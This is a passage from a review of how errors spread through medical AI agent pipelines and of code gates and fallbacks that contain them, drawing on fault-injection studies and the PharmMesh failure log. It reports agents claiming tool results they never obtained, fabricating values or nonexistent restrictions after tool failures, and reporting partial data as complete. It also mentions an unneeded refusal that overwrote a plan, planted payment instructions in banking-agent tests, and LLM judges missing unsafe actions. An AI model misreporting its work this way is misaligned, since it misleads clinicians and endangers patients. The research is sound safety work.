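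Agents handle a failure better when the tool reports it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which covers 1,920 trials of six models on general tasks, agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so some of the 58.8% probably reflects general suspicion. Asking the model to check the result after every call did not close the gap. An eight-month-old creatinine value would be an unreported failure, because it is an ordinary number in the usual units.

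Some agents report a result without running the tool. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and traced much of it to the surrounding code. No tool ran in 469 of the runs with commercial models. In 462 of those, the model had written the tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the code accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this code and in 93.5% with its own function-calling interface, so better engineering could remove many of these errors.

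As Soni (2026) points out in *ToolFailBench*, a model that never calls a needed tool can get the same final-answer score as one that calls it and ignores the result.

### A false statement in shared notes

Agents often write down their findings so that later steps can use them. Some medical systems run several agents in different roles, such as a radiologist and a pathologist, that read and add to a shared discussion. A false statement in that discussion becomes input for every agent that follows.

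In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six medical multi-agent systems on 14,400 cases, which combined medical text and image questions with different underlying models. A language model auditor flagged unsupported statements about the case in 16.63% of them. These statements usually appeared when an agent first read the case and often remained in later rounds. The true rate may be lower, because medical experts who checked a sample found more false alarms than missed errors.

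In one case, an agent looking at an image of a specimen chose the right answer but described the specimen's label as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. Checking the first agent's answer would have missed the error, which was in the description.

Discussion seldom corrected such mistakes. In 98.42% of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the source. In MedAgents, one of the six systems, agents left conflicts unresolved in 4.7% of audited steps at the first review and in 82.2% by the third round of analysis. Part of that rise is probably a selection effect, because the cases that reach a third round are likely to be those where agents still disagree.

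Returning to the source could change the outcome. In a question about placing breathing tubes in patients aboard a helicopter, a reviewing agent pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes. Zhu and colleagues did not test systems that search documents or call tools, so the rates may differ in a retrieval pipeline. Notes can also help, as they did in Chen and colleagues' system, which tagged each note with the search round that produced it. The tags make a false note easier to trace but do not stop the model from using it.

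### Too many tasks in one context

Shared context can cause errors even when everything in it is true. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks, which involved finding research abstracts, extracting details from discharge notes and calculating doses. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, a controlling program called an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker agent with one tool, then merged the replies.

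| Accuracy | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, four models pooled | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Orchestrated agents, four models pooled | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |
| Orchestrated agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |

Klang and colleagues ran ten batches of each size for every model and arrangement. At 80 tasks, the single GPT-4.1-mini agent used 3.9 million tokens (word fragments), while the orchestrated version used 60,000. The team suggests that separate workers do better because each model call contains only the material for one decision.

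The experiment does not isolate that explanation. The workers also had fewer tools to choose from, and some large single-agent batches on Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B failed to return any answer in the required format. Such a failure loses the whole batch, while a wrong calculation affects one task. The models are also old and mostly small. Still, a single GPT-4.1-mini agent matched workers running the same model at five tasks and fell far behind them at 80, which makes the number of tasks in one context a likely cause. A hospital that asks one agent to process a whole ward's charts in a single session would be taking avoidable risks, including mixing up patients.

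### Further reasoning that overturns a right answer

Many agents review a draft before finishing it. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) tested what happens when a program forces a model to keep reasoning after it has answered. If the model's reasoning was shorter than a set minimum, the program kept showing the model its earlier reasoning and asking it to continue reflecting until the total reached the minimum.

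MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, answered questions about research abstracts with the relevant abstract in its input, which amounts to perfect retrieval. Of its initially correct answers, 13.2% became wrong after further reasoning. The larger MedGemma 27B answered a broad set of medical questions without any evidence, and 1.8% of its initially correct answers became wrong. Because the models and questions both differed, the sevenfold gap cannot be attributed entirely to the evidence.

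Comparing accuracy on only the PubMedQA questions, which are about paper abstracts, is fairer. The table shows the effect of raising the minimum from 128 to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | With the abstract | Without the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 75.2% → 63.8% | 32.7% → 39.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1% → 70.1% | 42.6% → 50.0% |

More reasoning lowered both models' scores when they had the abstract as evidence and raised them when they did not. Three general models from the same family, Gemma-3, showed the same pattern. Even so, the lowest score with the abstract was well above the highest score without it.

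Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that a model with good evidence often finds the answer at once, so each further round of reflection is mainly a chance to abandon it. Taking five separate answers and choosing the most common one avoided most of the damage, and MedGemma 4B scored 74.3% that way. The test used small models that were forced to reflect, and stronger models that decide when to stop may behave differently. But an agent that must review its draft several times is in a similar position, so its designers should measure how often the review turns a right answer into a wrong one.

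### Why ten steps at 95% do not simply give 60%

A common estimate of an agent's reliability multiplies the success rates of its steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. For ten steps at 95% each, that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so about four runs in ten would contain at least one error.

The steps are rarely independent, because errors cluster in difficult cases. Suppose every step of a ten-step pipeline succeeds for the 90% of patients with tidy records, and each step succeeds only half the time for the rest. The average success rate per step is 95%, and all ten steps succeed for about 90% of patients. With the same average, the share of runs in which all ten steps succeed can range from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same runs.

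The simple calculation also treats every error as permanent. Let qₙ be the chance that the agent's working information is right after n steps, e the chance that a step introduces an error, and r the chance that a step corrects an existing one. Then

qₙ₊₁ = (1 − e) × qₙ + r × (1 − qₙ).

The agent starts with correct information, so q₀ = 1. With e at 5%, the result after ten steps depends heavily on r.

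| Chance that a step corrects an existing error | Chance of being right after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 7.6% | 71% |
| 30% | 86% |

The 7.6% is the share of errors that Chen and colleagues recovered in the second search round. A search round is not the same as an agent step, so the 71% is only an illustration.

Agents can fail to correct an error even when they have evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found such unused evidence in 90% of 29 failed runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent it reviews may also repeat that agent's mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a risk factor for errors that spread between agents, along with free-text handoffs, where a wrong statement can more easily pass as valid.

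A developer therefore has to run the whole pipeline to get a usable estimate. Testing each step on correct inputs gives a value for e but no information about r, which determines whether an early mistake survives.

### Experiments that put faults into medical agents

The most direct way to measure how a mistake spreads is to insert a known error into a working agent and compare the outcome with a run without the error. Few experiments have done this with medical agents, and the main ones date from 2026.

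The largest study is by Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*. Their agents worked in a simulated record system on 255 test tasks, 60 of which required a change to the record, such as placing an order. The team inserted 806 faults per model setup. Some tools returned an old result or another patient's data, others gave an error or a preliminary value that conflicted with the record, and some timed out while saving a change. A run succeeded only if the answer was right and the agent had made every required change to the record and no forbidden changes.

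The team tested eight small open models in nine setups. When a tool failed during a task that a setup could otherwise solve, the setup failed the task in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs. Tool failures lowered the success rate of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on from 87.8% to 44.8% across all tasks. These rates apply only after a tool has failed, so they don't show how often tools fail in a hospital. The strongest current models may recover more often than the small models tested.

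Timeouts during a change to the record were especially hard to handle because an agent could not tell from the message alone whether the change had been saved. In 60 runs the system saved the change and then reported that the outcome was unknown, and in another 60 it gave the same message without saving anything. When Qwen3-8B followed a simple rule to retry, it created 51 duplicate entries in the 60 runs where the change had been saved, compared with five without the rule.

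Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted 416 errors into logs of completed agent runs to test whether other models would detect them. The agent did not continue from the altered step, so the experiment did not measure how the errors would affect later steps. About three-quarters of the inserted errors left the final answer unchanged, so checking only the answer would miss them. In 38 of the logs, Ghafouri deleted the laboratory check that should come before an order, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38.

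*Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) used 30 synthetic cases, each with an early clinical error that could lead to unsafe treatment. A multi-agent pipeline scored 4.07 points higher than a single model, but the evaluation combined eight measures of quality, only one of which was preventing the spread of errors. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) found that human interventions at weak points could change the course of a diagnosis.

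Zhan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could recover if code re-read the record after a suspicious result. Their software, MedGuard, checks that data belong to the right patient and that a change hasn't already been saved before repeating it. MedGuard raised the success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on the tasks that each setup could solve without a fault. Many of the faults were therefore reversible while the agent was still working, because the correct information was still in the record.

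On a different set of tasks, the same software, MedGuard, reduced Qwen3.5-9B's successful runs from 481 to 297 out of 732. Judging by the logs, the error messages were the likely reason. The record system had returned details of what was wrong with each request, but MedGuard replaced them with a general notice that verification had failed. Without those details, the agent kept sending invalid requests and never made the required changes.

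## Which errors can fixed checks between the steps stop?

MedGuard could recover from many faults because each fact it checked had one right answer in the record, such as which patient a result belonged to or whether an order had already been saved. Deterministic gates work best on rules that depend on such facts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tested general tool-using agents, calls these rules state-decidable, meaning that code can determine from the current data whether an action breaks them.

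Language models can fail at checks that are trivial for code. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites an experiment in which six models made 1.2 million calls to patient-record tools and often failed to notice that the patient's identity did not match. Code can compare two identifiers and stop the run if they differ.

The apixaban dose for atrial fibrillation is also easy to specify. The gate counts the criteria that the patient meets,

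n = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily if n is 2 or 3, and 5 mg twice daily otherwise. The gate blocks any draft with a different dose.

The same code can check whether it has enough data. For the 82-year-old with a creatinine of 1.7, n is at least 2 even if his weight is missing. With a creatinine of 1.2 and no weight, n could be 1 or 2, so the gate would have to report that the data are insufficient, whereas a language model might fill in a plausible weight and continue.

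Every such check has a blind spot, usually in the data or rule it relies on.

| What the code checks | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a result | A creatinine value from eight months ago | A recent value from a mislabeled blood sample |
| Age, from the date of birth | A miscalculated age | A wrong date of birth in the record |
| Dose | Apixaban 15 mg once daily | 5 mg twice daily, calculated from a wrong creatinine |
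| Interactions | Itraconazole added to apixaban 2.5 mg | A drug the patient takes that is not in the record |
| Required sources | A draft written without the apixaban label | A label the model received but did not use |
| Quotations | A quoted sentence that is not in the label | A real sentence that does not support the claim |

### Calculators and the models that use them

The best-known evidence for leaving arithmetic to code is an experiment by Goodell and colleagues, in which purpose-built calculators prevented most of the wrong answers by both LLaMA-based and GPT-based agents. Ahn adds that the calculators also beat retrieval and a tool for running code. A finished calculator removes a problem with each of these methods. With retrieval alone, a model may find the right formula and still get the arithmetic wrong, while a model that writes its own code has to get the formula right first.

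The LLaMA-based agents failed more than three times as often as the GPT-based ones, even though calculators did the arithmetic for both. The remaining errors probably came from the steps left to the model, which were choosing a calculator, filling in the values and reporting the result.

Choosing the right calculator can be hard. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions covering 35 medical calculators. On a subset of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66.0%, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The confidence intervals overlap and o1 is an old model, so this is weak evidence of how people compare with current models. Comprehension failures caused 49.3% of the best models' errors, and gaps in their knowledge of the calculators caused only 7.1%. If an agent misreads the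 case and picks the wrong risk score, a gate that repeats the calculation will get the same result and let the error through.

The calculator may also be wrong. *AgentMD* describes a system in which language models wrote more than 2,000 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a manual evaluation of 100 of them, the calculators passed 91.6% of unit tests, which compare a program's output with a known answer. Ahn puts the share with correct computing logic at 87.6%. If the sample is typical, about 250 of the 2,000 have wrong or incomplete logic. The most common fault was a missing executable function, which produces no number. A wrong formula is worse because it gives every similar patient the same wrong answer.

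TDM-AID, a prototype tested at a Malaysian hospital, is an example of a calculator working perfectly inside a larger system. It advises on vancomycin, an antibiotic with a narrow safe range, so pharmacists measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose. Code does the calculations, OpenAI's GPT-4o interprets them, and a retrieval engine supplies guidelines. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that two expert pharmacists compared the system's output on 30 past cases with the original consultations.

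The calculation module was right every time. The parts that depended on the language model scored a median of 83% for clinical judgment and core recommendations but 58% for predictions. The advice on when to take the next blood sample failed in all 30 cases. In 17% of cases (about five patients), the system recommended a dose above a safety threshold the researchers had set in advance.

A correct calculation therefore did not guarantee an acceptable dose. The threshold could have been used as a fixed check between the model's recommendation and the pharmacist's screen. It would have stopped those five recommendations, though some may have been defensible, since a screening threshold only marks doses for review. Thirty cases from one hospital are too few to estimate how often such doses would appear elsewhere.

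### A log of 31 failures

The most detailed public account of deterministic gates in a medical agent pipeline describes PharmMesh, an experimental system that drafts medication plans for a pharmacist to review. Its six agents, which run on models from different providers, prepare the patient's data, retrieve evidence, write the plan, audit it for compliance, challenge it and coordinate the work.

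In February and March 2026 the developer kept an "escape register", a log of each failure's cause, its fix and the test of that fix. By the end of March the developer had run the pipeline 81 times on four synthetic patients, and the register had 31 entries. Of the 21 entries the developer marked as closed, 16 led to gates, three led to repairs of the document collection, search or data summary, and two were artifacts of the test cases.

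One early entry concerned digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys clear and that becomes toxic not far above its useful levels. A test patient with kidney disease was taking it. The document collection included tables for adjusting the dose, but the similarity search ranked them too low to return. The developer added a gate that checks the patient's record for digoxin along with a high blood level, an interacting drug or a symptom of toxicity. If it finds digoxin and any of these, the code fetches seven named documents, whatever the search returned.

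The planning agent received and cited the required documents in seven of nine relevant runs. Fetching by exact filename also creates a maintenance task, because the code will keep fetching the old guideline if someone adds a new one under another name.

In another case, two agents had different information about the same patient. The planning agent received the patient's social history, but the agent that challenged the plan received "N/A" because the code that summarized the record for it did not recognize that category. The fault was in ordinary code, and the solution was to repair it.

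Age caused a similar problem. A language model calculated one patient's age from the date of birth and got 85 in one run and 86 in another. The developer had already written code to calculate the age, but none of the agents received the result. Once the agents received it, the age was 86 every time. A test of that function alone would have passed even before the repair.

A more disruptive error occurred when the planning agent left one of a patient's ten drugs out of the plan. The resulting revision passed through four later agents, and the run took 41 minutes instead of the usual 11 to 13. Code now lists every active drug and the laboratory tests it requires before planning starts. The developer reports that later plans covered all the drugs at the first attempt.

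The most dramatic failure began when the code that processed the auditing agent's report added its own diagnostic messages to the list of violations. The next component treated these messages as clinical problems and requested a revision, although there was nothing to revise. The planning agent replied with a 4,821-character refusal, and the pipeline saved it over the approved 91,479-character plan. For another patient, a 6,080-character commentary on the revision request replaced a plan of about 67,000 characters.

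The developer responded by adding a filter for diagnostic messages and a gate that restores the previous draft if a revision is less than half as long. But length is a crude substitute for content. The gate would pass a revision that dropped the bleeding warning but stayed long, and it would undo a cut of more than half even if the cut was justified.

PharmMesh labels each plan green, yellow or red for urgency, and at first the label depended on whether the reviewing agent objected to the plan. One patient had clear signs of digoxin poisoning, including a blood level of 2.1 ng/mL, low potassium, a slow heartbeat and yellow-tinted vision. Yet the reviewing agent agreed with the plan in 6 of 16 runs, and that agreement alone would have produced a green label.

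The reviewing agent's agreement was reasonable, because the plan was good and called for urgent care. But the pharmacist needed the label to describe the danger to the patient. As the plans improved, the agent raised fewer objections, and the warning became weaker.

The new gate calculates the danger from the record and can only raise the urgency. A toxic digoxin level with symptoms makes the label red, whatever the reviewing agent concludes, and a less serious finding makes it at least yellow. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends the same one-way rule for agents in general, so that a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval but never the reverse.

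### How much 81 runs can show

The developer found the failures on four synthetic patients and then validated the gates on the same four. Because the gates are deterministic, repeated runs mainly confirm that the code is stable and provide little evidence about whether its rules suit other patients.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a gate fails on a share f of patients, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent patients is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record solves

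(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

The value of f is about 4% for 81 independent patients and 53% for four. Even 53% is too favorable to the gates, because the developer built them around these four patients instead of testing them on new patients drawn at random.

The design also provides little evidence about false alarms. Three of the four patients were taking digoxin or warfarin, an older anticoagulant, and had findings that the drug gate was meant to flag, so only the fourth could be used to test whether the gate raises false alarms.

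Some of the records conflict. The developer reports that a final safety audit ran in all 81 runs, but a breakdown of 42 runs shows it covered none of the first eight and 14 of the next 23. In one place the records list the 91,479-character plan as lost, and in another as saved by the new filter. The gate that restores overwritten drafts did not activate in any run, so the developer verified it only by reading the code.

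The drug gate also has rules only for warfarin and digoxin. If the 82-year-old's record went through PharmMesh, the gate would find neither drug and classify him as normal, although apixaban, like warfarin, is an anticoagulant.

The date check would do more for him. It classifies any result more than 30 days old as "profoundly stale" and adds a warning to every agent's input, so the input would at least show that his creatinine value was old. But no rule raised the urgency when data were old. The one test patient who took neither drug had 24-day-old laboratory results, and the fixed rules alone would have made the label green. It was red only because the reviewing agent objected. The developer logged this as an open problem.

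Exact rules also need exact definitions. One description of the digoxin rule requires three findings for the highest severity: a level of at least 2.0 ng/mL, a symptom of toxicity and an interacting drug. The pseudocode requires only the first two. A patient with a level of 2.1 ng/mL who was vomiting but took no interacting drug would get a red label under the pseudocode and might get a yellow one under the description. Both versions treat 1.9 and 2.0 very differently, although the developer notes that patients with low potassium or poor kidney function can develop toxicity below the threshold.

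Several gates and repairs caused new failures. The date check at first wrote its warnings into the date fields, which corrupted data for later agents. While generalizing another set of safety rules, the developer accidentally removed a check for a dangerous interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic. In the digoxin case, the code corrected quotations in the first draft, then had to correct five new errors of the same kind that the revision introduced.

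PharmMesh resembles the Simplex architecture from control engineering, in which a simple, verified controller can override a complex one. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) explains that this design can guarantee safety even if nobody fully understands the complex controller. The paper adds that the design is hard to apply to language model agents because their failures come from unreliable reasoning and unexpected sequences of steps rather than hardware faults.

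The design also depends on checks that are independent of the agents, since a check that relies on the same faulty input will make the same mistake. By the developer's count, 11 of PharmMesh's 29 gate functions read the patient's record directly, and the other 18 depend on text or data that the agents produced. Even the 11 use the same record as the agents, so a late laboratory result would cause errors in both.

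### Exact quotations that leave claims unsupported

Code can check a quotation simply by searching the source for the same words. PharmMesh does this for every quotation in a plan. In the first drafts for the four patients, 24 of 53 quotations passed, the code corrected another 24, and five came from a different source than the one cited. The developer reports no fabricated quotations.

That result depends on a lenient definition. If a quotation has no exact match but shares at least 70% of its words with the evidence, the code removes the quotation marks and keeps the sentence as a paraphrase. It did this ten times in those drafts. Suppose a plan quoted a 12-word sentence from the apixaban label but changed only "2.5 mg" to "5 mg". Eleven of the 12 words (92%) would match, so the code would keep the wrong dose and its citation.

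*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that exact matching has limits too. The study tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes. Each model received sections of four clinical guidelines and had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Code checked whether the quotation was in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and words replaced by an ellipsis. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

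The table gives results for six of the models as shares of all their claims. For the last column, the judge also searched the guideline sections given to the model, looking for evidence missing from the model's quotations.

| Model | Has a matching quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
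| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A gate that only matched text would accept almost every claim by the first five models. That includes the roughly 60% of claude-opus-5's claims whose quotations omitted part of the claim. In one of these, the model advised a pregnant patient to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but did not mention 12 weeks.

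Most of the unsupported details were additions of this kind. The wider search recovered much of the missing support, so the models had often read the evidence but quoted too little of it. Longer sentences were harder to support, but length explained only part of the difference between models. An instruction to support every point of each claim helped most models but did not fully solve the problem.

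The judge's verdicts appear sound. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of 70 claims without seeing its verdicts, and both agreed closely with the judge (0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect). However, the conditions were favorable because the team had written the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers. Claims may be less well supported when the retrieval engine misses the right passage.

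A coded gate could also require every number in a claim to appear in its quotation, which would flag the "12 weeks" in the aspirin example. It would not catch a model changing "should" to "must" or applying advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Zhang and colleagues found both errors, though less often than added details.

A claim can be wrong even when its source fully supports it. An exact quotation from the April 2025 apixaban label would fully support recommending andexanet, which has since left the US market. Text matching also cannot detect deceptive grounding, such as citing a genuine sentence about rivaroxaban to support a claim about apixaban, unless another check compares the drug names.

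### Guidelines as enforceable rules

PharmMesh's developer added most gates after something went wrong. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose starting from the guidelines instead. Their runtime, the software that executes an agent's steps, would translate each request into a plan and check every step against a shared set of rules.

One example is a patient whose colorectal cancer has spread and carries an activating KRAS mutation. Cetuximab is contraindicated for such patients, but a language model might still suggest it. In the proposed system, a database query fetches the mutation and the medication list, and a model drafts possible treatments. A rule forbids the combination of this mutation, cetuximab's drug class and a recommendation to use it. If the draft contains all three, the runtime replaces the recommendation with a warning and logs the event.

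The proposal covers six kinds of rule:

- contraindications and required steps from guidelines
- correct codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests
- a traceable source for every claim
- limits that depend on the patient's history and latest results
- restrictions on who may use which data
- uncertainty and justified exceptions

The last kind keeps the system from becoming too rigid. An oncologist may reasonably depart from a guideline when a patient has no standard treatment left. Zheng and colleagues would therefore block only violations of hard rules and let a clinician override softer rules by signing and giving a reason. They would translate only the near-deterministic parts of a guideline into code and leave ambiguous passages to judgment.

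Somebody still has to decide which rules the system should enforce without exception and which exceptions the others need. If the programmers encode a soft recommendation as a prohibition, the system will refuse appropriate treatment. If they leave out an exception, it will consistently refuse appropriate treatment to the patients that exception covers. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing each set of rules on past patients and measuring how often it wrongly refuses or wrongly permits a treatment. They have not built the system, so no such rates exist yet.

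Older decision-support software offers some evidence that patient-specific rules can work. Clinicians override about 90% of untailored drug interaction alerts, but Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 randomized trial in which alerts tailored to intensive care patients reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. The trial tested alerts to clinicians, so it supports precise rules but does not show that an agent would behave safely under them.

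A narrower approach limits the actions available to the agent. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes software that sits between a language model and medical devices. Ordinary code determines which data the model can see, which proposals it can make and what effects those proposals can have. The model can still misread an alarm, but the gateway is designed to prevent the model's proposals from operating the device. The developers tested the design without a physical device or a clinical network, and they state that their work does not establish clinical safety.

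Outside medicine, researchers have built and tested systems that turn written policies into gates. *NOMOS* (2026) applied the same three banking rules to agents running on two unrelated models, in tests where an attacker planted payment instructions. Some harmful payments still went through because the payees were already in the account's history. This happened in 2.8% of the gated tests with one model and 7.9% with the other. The gate worked the same way for both models, which differed in how often they made a harmful payment that the rules allowed.

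A medical gate that checks only whether a dose appears on the apixaban label has the same weakness. It will accept 5 mg twice daily for the 82-year-old, because that is the right dose for many other patients.

Blocking a wrong action also does not complete the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that gates rescued only some of the tasks in which an agent would otherwise have broken a rule without any error message, because the agent could fail to find a permitted alternative after the block. The gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. A gate that rejects apixaban 5 mg prevents the 82-year-old's overdose, but he remains unprotected against stroke until the pipeline or a clinician provides the right prescription.

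## What should the pipeline do when a step fails?

When a gate blocks a wrong apixaban dose or a search finds nothing, the patient still needs a decision. A fallback is what the pipeline does instead of the failed step. The pipeline can try the step again, redo part of the work, switch to another source or a simpler rule, show an incomplete answer, or pass the case to a person. A fallback can start only after something detects the failure.

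### Visible and silent failures

A visible failure produces a signal, such as a timeout, an outage message or output that code cannot read. A silent failure looks like a success, as when a search returns a convincing passage about the wrong drug. An empty search falls between the two, because code can easily detect that there are no results, but the search engine usually reports that it ran normally.

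In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much the signal matters. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as a fictional patient's hemoglobin, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. A second model marked an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or blamed a restriction that did not exist. It marked 14.1% of the 688 answers as dishonest.

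| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message (server fault or timeout) | 0% |
| "OK", with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated information | 18.6% |
| "OK", with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| "OK", with a placeholder for a hidden value | 45.3% |

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that incomplete data caused the most trouble. They gave four models 30 general office and database tasks and set a tool to fail in 2,100 runs. When the tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it added up only half the rows.

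The two results are compatible. In the first experiment, the missing text included the requested value, so the gap was obvious. In the second, the remaining rows were enough to calculate a believable total. A medication list that stops halfway would resemble the second case, since an agent could check every drug on the list and still miss an omitted one that interacts with apixaban.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a supervisor, which combined a stronger model with checks in code. It cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data were partial. The supervisor started after an error appeared, and it never acted in 224 of 324 partial-data runs. To catch silent failures, the trigger has to check the content, for example by comparing the number of drugs received with the number in the record.

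### Trying again

Retrying helps with faults that pass quickly. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry after a timeout or a locked database had a 50% chance of working, so two retries would fix 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of such faults. Retrying never fixed refused permissions or missing files. The supervisor's instructions therefore allowed one or two retries for temporary faults and none for refused permissions.

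The pipeline can safely repeat a failed search, but repeating an order can give a patient two doses. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a simple retry rule produced 51 duplicate entries with Qwen3-8B, while MedGuard produced none in any of the nine setups. MedGuard lists matching entries before sending an order and again after a timeout. If exactly one new entry has appeared, it treats the order as saved. If none has, it sends the order once more, and if there are several, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

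That method works only if a saved order appears immediately and nobody else is entering the same order. When the researchers briefly hid the saved entry, all four models failed all 60 runs. When a second writer added an equivalent entry, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120. On a busy ward, a nurse and an agent could easily request the same blood test within seconds of each other. If each order had a unique number and the record system rejected repeated numbers, the agent's own retries would not create duplicates.

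Recovery can also give a weak agent more chances to do damage. Among 202 faulty runs that required a change to the record, MedGuard reduced the number with forbidden changes from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but raised it from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the Llama runs that would otherwise have stalled probably continued and made a wrong change.

### Repairing from the first faulty step

If the agent fetched an old creatinine value in its second step, it can keep the age and weight from the first step, but everything it derived from the creatinine is suspect. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, built a system that repairs failed answers on this principle. It numbers every reasoning step, search and set of retrieved passages in a finished run. A small diagnosis model then looks for the earliest fault and chooses one of four repairs:

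- If the answer is right but badly worded, the system rewrites only the answer.
- If the evidence was sufficient, it reasons again from the first wrong step, using the passages already retrieved.
- If a sensible query found too little, it writes at least three new versions of the query and retrieves more passages.
- If the query itself rested on a mistake, it makes a new plan from that point.

In tests on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Doctor-RAG repaired 12.4% to 22.5% of the wrong answers, while rerunning the whole pipeline repaired 6.9% to 16.6%. The ranges cover three agent designs and two models of about 8 billion parameters. Doctor-RAG was also faster, taking 233 to 403 seconds for each batch of failed answers, compared with 474 to 927 for complete reruns.

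Some of that advantage may come from the scoring. For badly worded answers, the system produced at least ten alternative wordings, and the researchers counted a success if any of them matched. Missing evidence was harder to repair. The system fixed 17.1% of the failures in which a sensible query returned too little and 13.1% of those caused by a misdirected query.

A hospital could not use the system as tested, because it works only on answers already known to be wrong and its diagnosis model receives the correct answer. The study included no medical questions, clinicians or patients. In a clinic, a gate would first have to detect the error. A date check that rejects the old creatinine value detects the fault and locates it, so the pipeline can discard the later steps without a diagnosis model. However, repeating the same record query might return the same old value, so the pipeline may need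 to get the value from another source.

### Another source or a simpler rule

The other source could be the laboratory system for the creatinine, or DailyMed for the label if the hospital's own index is down. A second source helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. With a backup index built from the same April label, the pipeline would still recommend andexanet.

Agents seem to have particular trouble when they lose a tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two normal runs of the same task reached the same final state 63.3% of the time. Timeouts barely lowered that figure, but when a tool disappeared, agents reached the same final state as in a normal run in only 39.9% of trials. Agents may also fail to find an available substitute. Every task in an experiment by Kaynar and colleagues had another route to the answer, yet agents got only 6.6% right when the system refused them permission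 to use a file. Designers should therefore specify the substitute in code wherever they can.

When the document search or the language model is unavailable, the pipeline can fall back on ordinary code that applies the label's three criteria to the 82-year-old's current data and returns 2.5 mg twice daily. This code checks less than the full pipeline does, because the three criteria do not cover itraconazole or other interacting drugs. It also needs an update whenever the label changes.

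Fallbacks run rarely, so their faults can go unnoticed. In PharmMesh, a fallback in the code that read an agent's report helped overwrite an approved plan. Developers should trigger each fallback in testing, including when two steps fail together.

### Partial answers and empty searches

If the dose rule works but the interaction checker is down, the pipeline can still show the dose, as long as a note beside it tells the doctor that drug interactions have not been checked. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stop when they should, accepts an answer that clearly labels the parts that could not be verified because a tool failed, but rejects one that works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

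An empty search needs the same treatment. Suppose a doctor asks whether apixaban interacts with a newly approved drug and the search returns nothing. The model may answer from memory that it knows of no interaction, although its training text may predate the drug. If the screen looks the same as after a successful search, the doctor will reasonably assume the answer has a source.

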